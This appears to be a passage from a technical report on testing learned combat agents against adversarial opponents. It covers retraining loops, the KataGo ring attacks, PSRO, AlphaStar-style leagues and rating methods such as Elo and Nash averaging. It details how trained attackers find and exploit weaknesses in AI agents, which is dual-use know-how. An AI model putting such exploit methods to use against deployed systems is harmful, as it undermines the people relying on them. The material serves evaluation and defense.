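In robot contests and in Go, researchers have retrained agents against the opponents that had beaten them. The retrained agents usually learned to stop those opponents, but they then lost to new learned opponents. Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on an air-combat agent.

### Attack, retrain, attack again

Retraining an agent against opponents that have beaten it is called adversarial training. When testers repeat it, each round has two steps. They first freeze the current blue policy *b*ₖ and train a red policy against it:

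*r*ₖ ≈ the *r* that makes U(*b*ₖ, *r*) smallest

They then freeze *r*ₖ and retrain blue. A share λ of blue's fights are against *r*ₖ, and the rest are against ordinary opponents, written *o*:

*b*ₖ₊₁ ≈ the *b* that makes λ·U(*b*, *r*ₖ) + (1 − λ)·U(*b*, *o*) largest

If λ is too low, blue may barely learn the defense. If it is 1, blue may forget how to fight anyone else.

This procedure is a form of alternating optimization, which improves one side while holding the other fixed and then swaps them. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes such competitive training as a zero-sum game. The aim is to find the blue policy with the best worst case:

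max over *b* of min over *r* of U(*b*, *r*)

However, retraining improves blue's result against one red policy, not against the worst one for blue. Blue can overfit to the policy it retrained against, just as it can to a script, so a high score against that policy becomes weak evidence of how blue would do against other opponents.

The loop can also return blue to an earlier policy. Suppose blue has to break left or right at the same moment as red commits to one side, and red wins if it picks the same side. If blue always breaks left, red learns to go left and wins every fight. Retraining teaches blue to break right, and the next red agent learns to go right. Another round of retraining teaches blue to break left again. Each time, testers would see blue's win rate rise from 0 to 100 percent, although blue had become no harder to beat. Blue's best policy is to choose each side with equal probability,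 which limits any red agent to winning half the fights.

*PATROL* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that repeated retraining is not guaranteed to converge, even in simple two-player zero-sum games. *Keep on Going* (2025), a study of humanoid robots, warns that the attacker may stop improving, leaving the robot overfitted to a weak opponent. The study therefore gives the attacker a separate reward for causing safety failures, instead of just reversing the sign of the robot's reward.

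### One round with the robots

*Adversarial Policies* describes a single round of retraining for the runner that kept falling over when a blocker lay on the ground. After the runner trained against that blocker alone, the blocker's win rate fell from nearly nine contests in ten to about one in ten. But the runner could no longer get past an ordinary blocker.

A second version of the runner trained against both blockers, one chosen at random for each contest. It resisted the trained blocker about as well as the first version did and kept more of its skill against the ordinary blocker. But the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of the time, about nine percentage points more than it had against the original runner.

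The researchers then trained new blockers against the two retrained runners. The new blockers won at least as often as the first one had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first had made the runner fall without touching it. This is some progress, since tripping over an obstacle is a less alarming fault than falling without contact. The researchers suggest that more rounds might protect against a wider range of attackers, but they did not test this.

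### KataGo's defended networks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers added ring positions to its training, using them as the starting points for only 0.08 percent of its self-play games. Even so, by May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against a KataGo network limited to 32 visits, or steps of search, per move.

Wang and colleagues then resumed training the attacker against the defended networks. They used another 1,154.9 GPU-days (days of computing on a V100, a data-center graphics processor), about half the computing used for the original attack. The attacker now won 47 percent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. At 100,000 visits it won seven of 40 games, or 17.5 percent, but with so few games the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 33 percent. It still won by surrounding a ring of stones, in a slightly different way.

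### Three defenses in Go

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defenses: training on positions the developers made by hand, repeated adversarial training, and a different kind of neural network.

For the first, they attacked later KataGo networks that had practiced on such positions for more than twice as long. The original attacker never beat the December 2023 network, but a version of the attacker with more training won 65 percent of games against it at 4,096 visits and 27 percent at 65,536.

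Another attacker, which started from an early version that had not yet learned the ring attack, found a new weakness. It led KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions kept it from recapturing. The attacker won 91 percent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, but did worse when KataGo searched more.

In February 2024, KataGo's developer added positions from both attackers to the program's training. By May, the ring attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the other attacker lost all 200 of its games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which used a larger, oblong ring. This attacker won 75 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 56 percent at 65,536.

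The second defense ran the full loop for nine rounds, starting from the undefended KataGo network of 2022. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the latest frozen attacker and the rest were self-play. Each retrained network soon beat that attacker more than 95 percent of the time at 256 visits. Each network could also beat the earlier attackers, probably because its training data still included all the earlier games.

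Finding the attacks took about 18 times as much compute as repairing the weaknesses they exposed. Training the nine attackers took 5,114 GPU-days in total, and the nine repairs took 282.

The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did badly against the networks they had trained to beat. But the ninth attacker, which trained for 1,005 GPU-days instead of the eighth's 308, could beat every network in the series. Against the last network, it won 59 percent of games at 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. If the researchers had stopped after round eight, they might have wrongly concluded that KataGo was now safe.

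Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers outside the loop, and neither had played against the intermediate networks. These attackers won 81 and 91 percent of their games against the final network at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096. The final network was also weaker at ordinary Go than the 2022 network it started from, which won 66 percent of their games when both used 4,096 visits.

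The third defense tested a suggestion from KataGo's developer that the weakness may come from its convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighborhoods. Such a network might learn a local test for whether a group of stones is safe, and this test might fail on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a vision transformer, which divides the board into patches and processes each patch using information from all the others. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans when it searches for 32,768 visits.

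Without further training, the original attacker won 2.5 percent of its games against the transformer at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, it won 78 percent at 65,536 visits. The weakness therefore does not come only from convolutional networks, and Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause.

The table compares the main results. Training compute is in GPU-days and includes compute inherited from earlier versions of each network or attacker. For the nine-round network, it also includes compute for the attackers used in its training.

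| Defense | Earlier attacker's win rate | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training | Network's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | 0% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 | 4,476 | 33,482 |
| Same network, two-stone attack | 0% | 91% at 512 visits | 1,865 | 33,482 |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 | 3,671 | 41,511 |
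| Nine rounds, attacker from the loop | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits; 42% at 65,536 | 7,337 | 28,296 |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the loop | About 3% at 300 visits | 81% at 512 visits; 4% at 4,096 | 1,401 | 28,296 |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 2,632 | 563 |

Nearly all the new attackers used some kind of ring, and the differences between the rings would hardly matter to a person. An amateur could usually have stopped these attacks by capturing the stones inside the ring first. The networks had learned to handle the rings in their training games without learning the general rule.

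### Can defense make attacks too expensive?

A defender might accept that attacks will always exist and try to make them require an impractical amount of computing. Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a system's resistance as the least computing needed to train an attacker that wins a given share of games while using no more computing per move than the defender. A successful attack shows that this minimum is no higher than the computing the attack used, but a failed attack does not show that it is higher, because a better method might have succeeded with the same amount.

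There is some evidence that defenses make attacks harder. Wang and colleagues needed more compute for each percentage point of win rate against the defended networks than against undefended ones. They consider it plausible that, with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of compute. The two attackers from outside the nine-round loop also stopped improving before they could beat the final network at high search, whereas the original ring attack had quickly progressed to beating the undefended KataGo at high search.

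In other results, however, later KataGo networks took less additional training to attack and lost more often. Attacking the May 2023 network took 1,155 GPU-days of additional training, and the attacker won 47 percent of games at 4,096 visits. The figures were 1,098 GPU-days and 65 percent for the December 2023 network, and 293 GPU-days and 75 percent for the May 2024 network. They don't prove that KataGo was getting easier to beat, because the training schedules differed and the last two attackers both started from the first, although a real enemy would also start from whatever had worked before.

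An attacker may still succeed after its progress stalls. The original ring attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked at high levels of search.

An armed force could easily afford the computing in these experiments. An enemy with a hundred V100s could use 293 GPU-days in about three days. Getting a copy of blue to train against would probably be much harder, so keeping blue's software secret may do more to hinder an attack than retraining blue again.

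### PATROL and its guarantee

*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that developers design nearly all defenses against a specific, known attack, which leaves the attacker free to design another. PATROL tries to avoid this by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither side can do better by changing its own. If *b\** and *r\** are such a pair in a zero-sum game, then for every red policy *r*,

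U(*b\**, *r*) ≥ U(*b\**, *r\**)

No attacker, even one blue has never faced, can push blue's expected result below the value on the right. In the left-or-right example, blue gets this guarantee by choosing at random.

PATROL trains several policies for each side. Each round, it matches every blue policy with the red policy that currently does best against it, then updates the blue policy with PPO. It does the same for red, and when training ends it picks the strongest policy on each side. Guo and colleagues report that the resulting agents resisted attacks better than agents trained by self-play, in tests that included the robot contests and *StarCraft II*.

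Guo and colleagues also prove that the method approaches an equilibrium to within an error ε, which comes from estimating expected results with a neural network. The proof assumes a smooth estimate and a limited learning rate. The number of fights needed grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many fights. The guarantee applies to training in the long run, so testers can't use it to determine how close a particular finished agent has come to equilibrium. The main experiments used only two policies per side, so the strongest opponent available in training could be much weaker than a true best response.

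Even a perfect equilibrium policy may lose. It guarantees blue the best possible worst-case result, but if red's missiles have twice the range of blue's, that result could be losing most fights. The guarantee also applies only to the game in the simulator, with its particular aircraft, weapons and number of players.

Peng and colleagues tested that last limit in 2025, using the bystanders they had trained to disrupt *StarCraft II* battles. On a simple map, an agent trained with PATROL won 98 percent of its battles without an attack and 82 percent against one attacker. When they changed the number of attackers and retrained the attackers, the agent's win rate fell to 38 percent. This doesn't contradict the proof, which covers only two-player zero-sum games, but it is a concern for combat testing because an enemy can send additional aircraft.

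### Separate attackers for repair and for the final test

An attacker used in retraining can't serve as the final test, because its later results show only whether the retraining worked against that attacker. Testers need new attackers that train only after developers have frozen the retrained blue agent.

The Go results suggest training at least two new attackers. One should start from the strongest known attacker, since most of the successful attacks on KataGo were variations on the ring attack. The other should start from scratch or from an early version, as the attacker that found the two-stone weakness did. If either one wins and the developers repair blue again, that attacker becomes part of the training material, so the next version must be tested against new ones. If an attacker takes three weeks to train, each repair delays the testers' approval of blue by at least three weeks.

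The new attackers may also need different training settings. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested 432 settings of a learned attack against six defenses and found little overlap between the strongest 5 percent for each defense. The attacks targeted agents working alone, without an opponent, but the same problem could arise in combat simulation. If testers reuse the settings that worked against the old blue agent, the new attackers may fail because those settings don't suit the repaired agent, making the repair look better than it is.

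It still makes sense to keep attacking a system during development. *GPT-Red* (2026), a study of language models, found that models trained against attackers that kept learning resisted unfamiliar attacks better than models trained against attackers that stayed fixed.

Testers also need to recheck blue's ordinary performance after every repair. Peng and colleagues retrained a *StarCraft II* team against their bystanders, and its win rate under attack rose from zero to 80 percent. But its win rate without the bystanders fell from 95 to 35 percent, a drop that testing only under attack would have missed.

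For a combat agent, the recheck should cover the scripted threats, the earlier learned opponents and routine flying, all from the same starting positions as before. It should also include enough fights to detect a moderate loss. With 100 fights before the repair and 100 after, the win rate typically differs by about 7 percentage points by chance alone when the two sides are evenly matched, so a nine-point drop like the retrained runner's could easily go unnoticed. With 1,000 fights each time, the typical chance difference falls to about 2 points.

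## Why does beating one opponent say little about the next?

Combat tactics can be non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors, where A beats B and B beats C, but C beats A. A blue agent that defeats the strongest red agent in a test can therefore lose to another red agent that the strongest one beats easily. So testers need a varied set of opponents, and researchers have developed several ways to produce one.

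### Three tactics in a circle

Consider two fighters beyond visual range, each using one of three tactics. In the early shot, a fighter launches its missile from far away. In the defensive turn, it turns away until an incoming missile runs out of energy, then comes back to attack. In the patient approach, it holds its fire until the target is too close to outrun the missile.

The defensive turn usually beats the early shot, because the shooter has wasted its missile. The patient approach usually beats the defensive turn, because the pursuer closes in while the defender faces away. The early shot usually beats the patient approach, because the missile arrives before the patient fighter is ready to fire. The table gives invented win rates for the tactic in each row.

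| | Against early shot | Against defensive turn | Against patient approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early shot | 50% | 10% | 90% |
| Defensive turn | 90% | 50% | 10% |
| Patient approach | 10% | 90% | 50% |

Suppose blue always takes the patient approach. It wins 90 percent of its fights against the defensive turn but loses 90 percent against the early shot, even though the defensive turn beats the early shot 90 percent of the time. A tester who hadn't run blue against the early shot might expect it to win. An average score would not reveal this weakness, because every tactic averages 50 percent.

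Blue can protect itself by mixing tactics. Score a win as +1 and a loss as −1, so that a 90 percent win rate is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the enemy uses the early shot, the defensive turn and the patient approach with probabilities *e*, *d* and *p*, blue's expected scores are:

early shot: 0.8(*p* − *d*)
defensive turn: 0.8(*e* − *p*)
patient approach: 0.8(*d* − *e*)

The enemy's mixture is an equilibrium if none of these scores is above zero, which requires *e* = *d* = *p* = 1/3. An agent that picks each of the three tactics with equal probability wins half its fights against any opponent in the table.

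The three tactics have equal shares only because the win rates are equal. If the patient approach beat the defensive turn just 60 percent of the time, the equilibrium would be one-ninth early shots and four-ninths each of the other two tactics. The early shot's share would fall, even though its own results hadn't changed, because the defensive turn, which beats it, would be safer to use.

### Training against the latest opponent

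Suppose developers start with an agent that takes the early shot and train each new agent only against the latest one. The first new agent learns the defensive turn, the second learns the patient approach, and the third returns to the early shot. Each agent beats its predecessor 90 percent of the time, so the training record looks like steady progress. But after 300 rounds, the newest agent still loses 90 percent of its fights to one of the three tactics, which a match against the agent from two rounds earlier would reveal.

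Real training can fail in related but less tidy ways. *AgilePE* trained a pursuing drone and an evading drone by simple self-play. By the end of every training run, the pursuer kept its target in view at a rate above 0.9. The paper treats this as a collapse of the contest rather than a success, and then trained against stored opponents instead.

### Skill and cycles in real games

If every contest were as circular as the one in the table, training could never produce a better agent. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that the games people enjoy have levels of skill, with cycles at each level. They picture such a game as a spinning top whose height represents skill and whose width represents the amount of cycling. The top is narrow at the bottom because few strategies lose to everything. It is wide in the middle, where many styles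 of play counter one another, and narrows again toward the tip, where skill decides most games.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that many games contain long cycles, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. The proof uses a set of numbered strategies that share a list of who should beat whom. Each strategy first signals its own number through harmless moves, reads its opponent's number, and then wins or loses on purpose as the list requires. The list can specify any results, including a cycle through the whole set. If both players can signal *n* bits before the outcome is settled, the set can hold 2ⁿ strategies, which gives 47 in tic-tac-toe and at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ in Go.

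Air combat simulators should also allow enormous cycles. AlphaDogfight agents see each other's exact attitude 50 times a second, so ten seconds of small stick movements, each carrying one bit, would be enough for 2⁵⁰⁰ strategies. But nobody would train an agent to fly like that, and the proof doesn't show that such cycles occur in ordinary training.

Czarnecki and colleagues look for the shape by sorting the strategies in a payoff table into groups. They compute the equilibrium mixture, put every strategy it uses into the first group, remove that group, and repeat with the rest. A group's rank measures skill and its size measures cycling. In the air combat example, all three tactics fall into one group. A fighter that flew straight and level and lost to all of them would form a second group by itself.

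The researchers applied this method to nine games, including Connect Four, small versions of Go and Hex, and *StarCraft II*. For each board game, they made about 1,000 agents, some of which tried to lose, from search programs with different depths and random seeds. All nine games had large groups in the middle and small ones at both ends.

They also tested how many opponents training requires. Starting with a population of the weakest agents, they repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that could beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but sufficiently large ones reached the strongest agent in almost every experiment. Outside such experiments, developers can't easily tell how large a population they need, because finding the exact size would require going through the entire game.

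The evidence is weaker for complex games. The *StarCraft II* data came from 900 agents produced in training a single program, AlphaStar, and later agents had trained to beat earlier ones. The earliest agents therefore lost to almost everything, which would create a narrow bottom in any game. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that they were studying AlphaStar's agents rather than *StarCraft II* as a whole. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020) later found that the amount of cycling among these agents correlated strongly with their strength, a different pattern from the one in Hex.

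In some games, the range of strategies doesn't narrow among the strongest players. In Blotto, two players secretly divide their units among several fields, and the player with more units on a field wins it. Playing it better requires mixing more strategies. Kuhn poker, a tiny game with hidden cards, seems to be similar. In combat beyond visual range, as in both games, each side has to commit without knowing what the other has done, so testers shouldn't assume that cycles disappear among their best agents.

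Even Go has a cycle that includes a superhuman program. KataGo beats novices, a novice can beat the attacking program that Wang and colleagues trained, and that program beats KataGo. In a pool of only these three players, the grouping method would put KataGo and the novice at the same level.

### Building a pool with PSRO

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a systematic way to build a set of opponents, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO). An "oracle" is a method for finding a best response, in this case reinforcement learning. The algorithm repeats four steps:

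1. Run fights between all the policies in the pool and record the average results in a payoff table.
2. Solve the table for its equilibrium mixture.
3. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from that mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the pool and return to step 1.

The original algorithm starts from a policy that acts at random. Here is how it would run on the three air combat tactics if it started with the early shot instead.

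| Round | Pool | Equilibrium mixture | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Early shot | All early shot | Defensive turn, which wins 90% |
| 2 | Early shot, defensive turn | All defensive turn | Patient approach, which wins 90% |
| 3 | All three | One-third of each | None of the three wins more than 50% |

In the first two rounds, PSRO produces the same agents as training against the latest opponent. In round 3, that simpler method would train against the patient approach alone and go back to the early shot. PSRO trains against all three tactics, so the early shot wins only half its fights and is no improvement.

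Suppose training then finds a fourth tactic that wins 60 percent of its fights against each of the others. PSRO adds it, and the mixture shifts entirely to it. The new tactic is a gain in skill rather than another member of the cycle. More generally, Czarnecki and colleagues prove that if a pool contains a complete group, any strategy that beats every member of the pool belongs to a higher group.

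However, training against an equilibrium mixture can leave gaps. In round 2 the mixture gives the early shot no weight, so the new agent never practices against it. Lanctot and colleagues warn that best responses to an equilibrium may not cope with situations that no equilibrium strategy reaches, so they give every stored policy at least a small share of the training fights.

PSRO also takes a lot of computing, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) attributes this mainly to the fights needed to fill in the payoff table. If red and blue each have 20 policies, adding one to each side creates 41 new pairings. At 1,000 fights per pairing and 300 seconds per fight, one round requires about 3,400 hours of simulated flight. Training the best responses also takes a lot of data, and *Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles* (2022) notes that reinforcement learning may not find a good one. If it doesn't,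 the pool can stop growing before strong tactics are discovered, and developers could mistake that for an equilibrium.

The theory behind PSRO mostly covers two-player zero-sum games. *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) points out that PSRO's guarantees don't hold outside such games, so they wouldn't apply to a simulation with a third, independent force.

Once testers have a red pool, they can freeze the finished blue agent and fly it against every member. They should report its worst result along with the average, since an agent that always takes the patient approach would have an average win rate of 50 percent against the three tactics but only 10 percent against one of them.

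### AlphaStar's league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for *StarCraft II*, trained in a league of agents with different roles. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of officially ranked human players. KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes which agents trained against each other.

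| Agent | Trains against | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Itself and all past players | General strength |
| Main exploiter | The main agents | Finding weaknesses in the main agents |
| League exploiter | All past players | Finding weaknesses that the whole league shares |

All of these agents periodically add frozen copies of themselves to the league, so the main agents have to learn to beat the exploiters' copies. After adding a copy, an exploiter can restart from an earlier agent trained on human games, which makes it more likely to find a different weakness next time. Main exploiters thus let developers search for failures repeatedly throughout training, while blue can still learn from the results.

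The main agents choose their opponents by prioritized fictitious self-play, which weights each opponent according to the learner's win rate against it, *x*. The drone pools described earlier used this method with the weights (1 − *x*)², which favor the hardest opponents. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an alternative, *x*(1 − *x*), which favors evenly matched opponents.

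With (1 − *x*)², an agent that takes the patient approach spends 76 percent of its training fights against the early shot, the tactic that beats it. With *x*(1 − *x*), it spends 21 percent of them against the early shot and most of them against its own tactic. The second rule is more useful when the hardest opponents are so strong that the learner almost never wins and learns little from fighting them.

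Training a league can require enormous computing power. *Minimax Exploiter* (Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues, 2024) reports that AlphaStar trained for 44 days on about 500,000 CPUs and 3,000 GPUs. A later system from Tencent trained a smaller network for 57 days on about 13,000 CPUs and 144 GPUs, with comparable results. *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), which used simulated football, left out the league exploiter to save computing power.

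### Faster exploiters

An exploiter that receives a reward only when a fight ends can take a long time to train. Bairamian and colleagues give it earlier feedback from the frozen main agent's own network, which estimates the return Q from each possible action. At each step before the end of a fight, the exploiter receives

*R* − αγ · max Q(*s′*, *a*)

where *R* is the ordinary reward, *s′* is the state that follows the exploiter's action, γ is the discount factor and α is a small weight. The maximum is over the main agent's possible actions *a*. Suppose the main agent's estimate can range from −10 to 10 and α is 0.01. A move that leaves the estimate at −6 earns the exploiter about 0.12 more than a move that leaves it at 6.

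The attackers in *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* needed their target's estimates throughout the match. This exploiter needs them only for its training reward, so once trained it can fight using only ordinary observations.

Basing an attacker's reward on its opponent's own estimate of its chance of winning works poorly if that estimate is wrong during the attack. The Go program KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent until shortly before it lost its ring of stones, so a reward based on that estimate would have given an attacker almost no early credit for the ring attack.

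Bairamian and colleagues tested the method on one-on-one duels in *For Honor*, a commercial sword-fighting game. They counted an exploiter as finished when it won 85 percent of its duels against the frozen main agent. In 100 hours, their league produced 16 finished exploiters, compared with 13 in a league that used only the reward for winning or losing.

They also tried an aggressive exploiter with an extra reward for each hit it landed, and a defensive one with a penalty for each hit it took. The main agents from the best run of each league then fought 1,000 duels per pairing. The table shows the win rate of each row's main agent, which is named after the exploiters in its league.

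| | Against Minimax | Against aggressive | Against standard | Against defensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax | – | 66% | 80% | 70% |
| Aggressive | 34% | – | 76% | 79% |
| Standard | 20% | 24% | – | 67% |
| Defensive | 30% | 21% | 33% | – |

Each agent beats all the agents below it, so this table has no cycles. The margins still depend on the pairing. The Minimax agent does better against the standard agent than against the defensive one, although the standard agent usually beats the defensive agent. The table covers only four agents from similar leagues, so it is weak evidence that *For Honor* has no cycles.

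### Keeping the opponents different

A large pool adds little if its members all fight alike. Song and colleagues saved time in PSRO by starting each new policy from the previous one. The resulting policies had similar styles, so the team gave them different shaped rewards. Testers who reuse an old red agent to save time could do the same. The *For Honor* results suggest trying several rewards, since the aggressive reward led to a stronger main agent than the standard reward did, and the defensive reward to a weaker one.

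In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy trained only against the competition organizers' baseline agent was effective only against that agent. The researchers therefore trained three agents to follow different strategies. They combined eight saved versions of each with the baseline to form a starting pool of 25 opponents, then trained further agents against it.

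Developers can also add a bonus for variety to the reward, based for example on how much a new red agent's win rates differ from those of the agents already in the pool. Suppose an existing red agent wins 50, 10 and 90 percent of its fights against three blue agents. A new agent that wins 52, 12 and 88 percent differs by a total of 6 percentage points and probably exposes the same weaknesses. One that wins 60 percent against each differs by 90 points and gives the testers new information. Comparing results is safer than comparing flight paths, because two agents can fly very differently and still exploit the same fault.

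The bonus shouldn't be so large that red earns it by losing in unusual ways. Czarnecki and colleagues warn against creating cycles by training agents to lose to some opponents, because there are too many ways to lose that teach the other agents nothing.

### Opponent pools in air combat

Several air combat studies train policies against pools of opponents. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) used a two-dimensional simulator of combat within visual range. Its aircraft, modeled on the Rafale fighter, fly at constant height with perfect information. The fighting policy trained in five stages, against stationary targets, randomly moving targets, a rule-based opponent, the policy from the third stage, and a mix of the policies from the first four stages. A separate "commander" network then learned when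 each aircraft should attack or escape.

In 1,000 fights between teams of three, the side with the commander won 63.7 percent, lost 16.2 percent and drew the rest. Its opponents had the same fighting and escape policies but chose between them at random, picking the fighting policy about three-quarters of the time. The result therefore measures the value of the commander, not of training against a mix of opponents. When the opponents always fought, the commander's side won nearly 50 percent.

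The fifth-stage fighting policy also outperformed the fourth-stage one. A policy would also beat its predecessor if training were cycling through strategies, so this result doesn't show whether the agent was progressing or cycling. Selmonaj and colleagues do not report results for every pairing of stages or count cycles.

Other projects differ in how they fill the pool or draw opponents from it. *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat*, which covers team combat beyond visual range, periodically creates a group of new policies and tests each against an opponent from the pool. *Autonomous Dogfight Decision-Making for Air Combat Based on Reinforcement Learning* builds its pool in phases and selects opponents with a Boltzmann rule, which turns scores into probabilities. *AgilePE* compared its drone policies against scripted opponents, so its results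 don't show whether the learned policies beat one another in cycles.

Developers who keep their past agents, as APL did in its Coliseum, could check for cycles directly, using a simple method described by Czarnecki and colleagues. The developers would make a table *A* with a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent and a 0 everywhere else, then compute the matrix product *A* × *A* × *A*. Each number on the diagonal of the result is the number of three-way cycles that agent belongs to. For the three air combat tactics, each number is 1. With ten saved agents, developers would need 45 pairings to check all 120 possible trios.

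Close results can create false cycles. If three agents are equally good, random variation in their win rates will make them appear to form a cycle one time in four, so developers should count only win rates clearly different from 50 percent.

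## How can testers tell whether a learned opponent is strong enough?

If a learned opponent fails to beat blue, either blue is hard to beat or the opponent is weak, and the score doesn't show which. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, ran into this problem when they trained a chess program and then trained attackers against saved versions of it. An attacker learned to beat an early version but failed against later ones. Yet the program was not especially good, since it could beat Stockfish, a standard chess engine, at level 5 but no higher. Timbers and colleagues think the attacker failed because it never found a first win to learn from.

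Testers therefore need separate evidence that the opponent is strong. The most common kind is a rating.

### What an Elo rating measures

APL's Coliseum used Elo ratings to estimate the strength of its agents. Under this system, the predicted chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their ratings, R_A and R_B:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 200 points means a 76 percent chance of winning, and a lead of 400 means 91 percent. After each fight, the program adjusts A's rating:

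new R_A = old R_A + k(S − P)

Here S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of a win, and k is often 16 or 32. With k = 32, the winner takes 16 points from an equally rated opponent.

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues show in *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) that the ratings settle when every agent's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose the early shot, the defensive turn and the patient approach each win 90 percent of fights against one of the other two and 10 percent against the other. If each tactic fights the other two once, it wins an average of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 fight. Equal ratings predict the same total, 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so all three tactics end up with the same rating. The formula then gives a 50 percent chance of winning for every pairing, although the true figure is always 90 or 10 percent.

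Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar failure among real Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat another 70 percent of the time, the second beat the program Zen in every game, and Zen beat the first 60 percent of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favorite in two of the three pairings. An extended version of Elo, which adds two numbers per agent to represent cycles like this one, predicted the right favorite in all three.

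*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that when a game has cycles, Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. If testers add a second copy of the patient agent to the pool, the early shot's average win rate rises from 50 to 63 percent and the defensive turn's falls to 37 percent, although no agent has changed. Pools with many saved copies from one training run can easily have this problem.

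For red-teaming, ratings fail worst with specialists. Suppose a pool contains blue, nine ordinary agents and one specialist attacker. The ordinary agents are evenly matched with each other, and blue beats each of them 60 percent of the time. The specialist beats blue 90 percent of the time but loses to each ordinary agent 90 percent of the time. If everyone fights everyone equally often, the specialist's rating settles about 275 points below blue's, which under the rating formula implies a 17 percent chance of beating blue. Testers who kept only the highest-rated opponents would discard the one that exposes blue's weakness. The attacker that beat KataGo likewise had only a novice's rating.

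### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues propose Nash averaging, which rates agents against an equilibrium mixture of agents instead of the whole pool. The method converts each win rate *w* to log-odds, ln(*w* / (1 − *w*)), so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 90 percent becomes about 2.2. It then treats the table of log-odds as a game in which two players each choose an agent, and finds an equilibrium mixture. If there are several, it takes the one that spreads its weight most evenly. An agent's score is its average log-odds against this mixture.

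In the air combat example, each tactic gets a weight of one-third and a score of 0. If testers add a copy of the patient agent, the original and the copy share that third, and every score stays at 0. In the pool with the specialist, blue gets 46 percent of the weight, the nine ordinary agents share another 46 percent, and the specialist gets 8 percent. All eleven agents score 0, so the specialist now ties with blue.

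However, these scores can change abruptly. Suppose the ordinary agents beat blue 51 percent of the time instead of losing to it. They now beat or tie everyone, so the equilibrium consists only of them. The specialist's score drops to −2.2, the lowest in the pool, although it still beats blue 90 percent of the time. Random variation in the measured win rates could cause such a change. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can jump like this. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) criticizes Nash averaging because the equilibrium may ignore part of the test set.

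Nash averaging still produces one number per agent, so it can't show which opponent beats blue. To find that, testers have to look at blue's row in the payoff table. Nash averaging also can't account for an opponent that nobody has trained.

### Exploitability and its lower bound

Exploitability measures an agent against the best possible opponent instead of those in a pool. In the notation used earlier, with *v* for the value of the game:

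exploitability of *b* = *v* − min over *r* of U(*b*, *r*)

In an even duel with a win worth +1 and a loss worth −1, *v* is 0. If a best response won 94 percent of the fights and lost the rest, blue's expected result would be 0.06 − 0.94 = −0.88, and its exploitability would be 0.88 out of a possible 1.

When the sides are unequal, as when an interceptor drone chases a bomber, nobody usually knows *v*. Testers can avoid needing it by measuring a blue policy and a red policy together:

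max over *b′* of U(*b′*, *r*) − min over *r′* of U(*b*, *r′*)

This adds the two policies' exploitabilities, and *v* cancels out. The result is zero only if neither side could do better by changing its policy.

Both formulas require a true best response, which is rarely possible to compute. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and Timbers and colleagues describe an exact calculation for it as barely feasible. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰. A trained opponent *r̂* is only one of the policies that red could fly, so:

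*v* − U(*b*, *r̂*) ≤ exploitability of *b*

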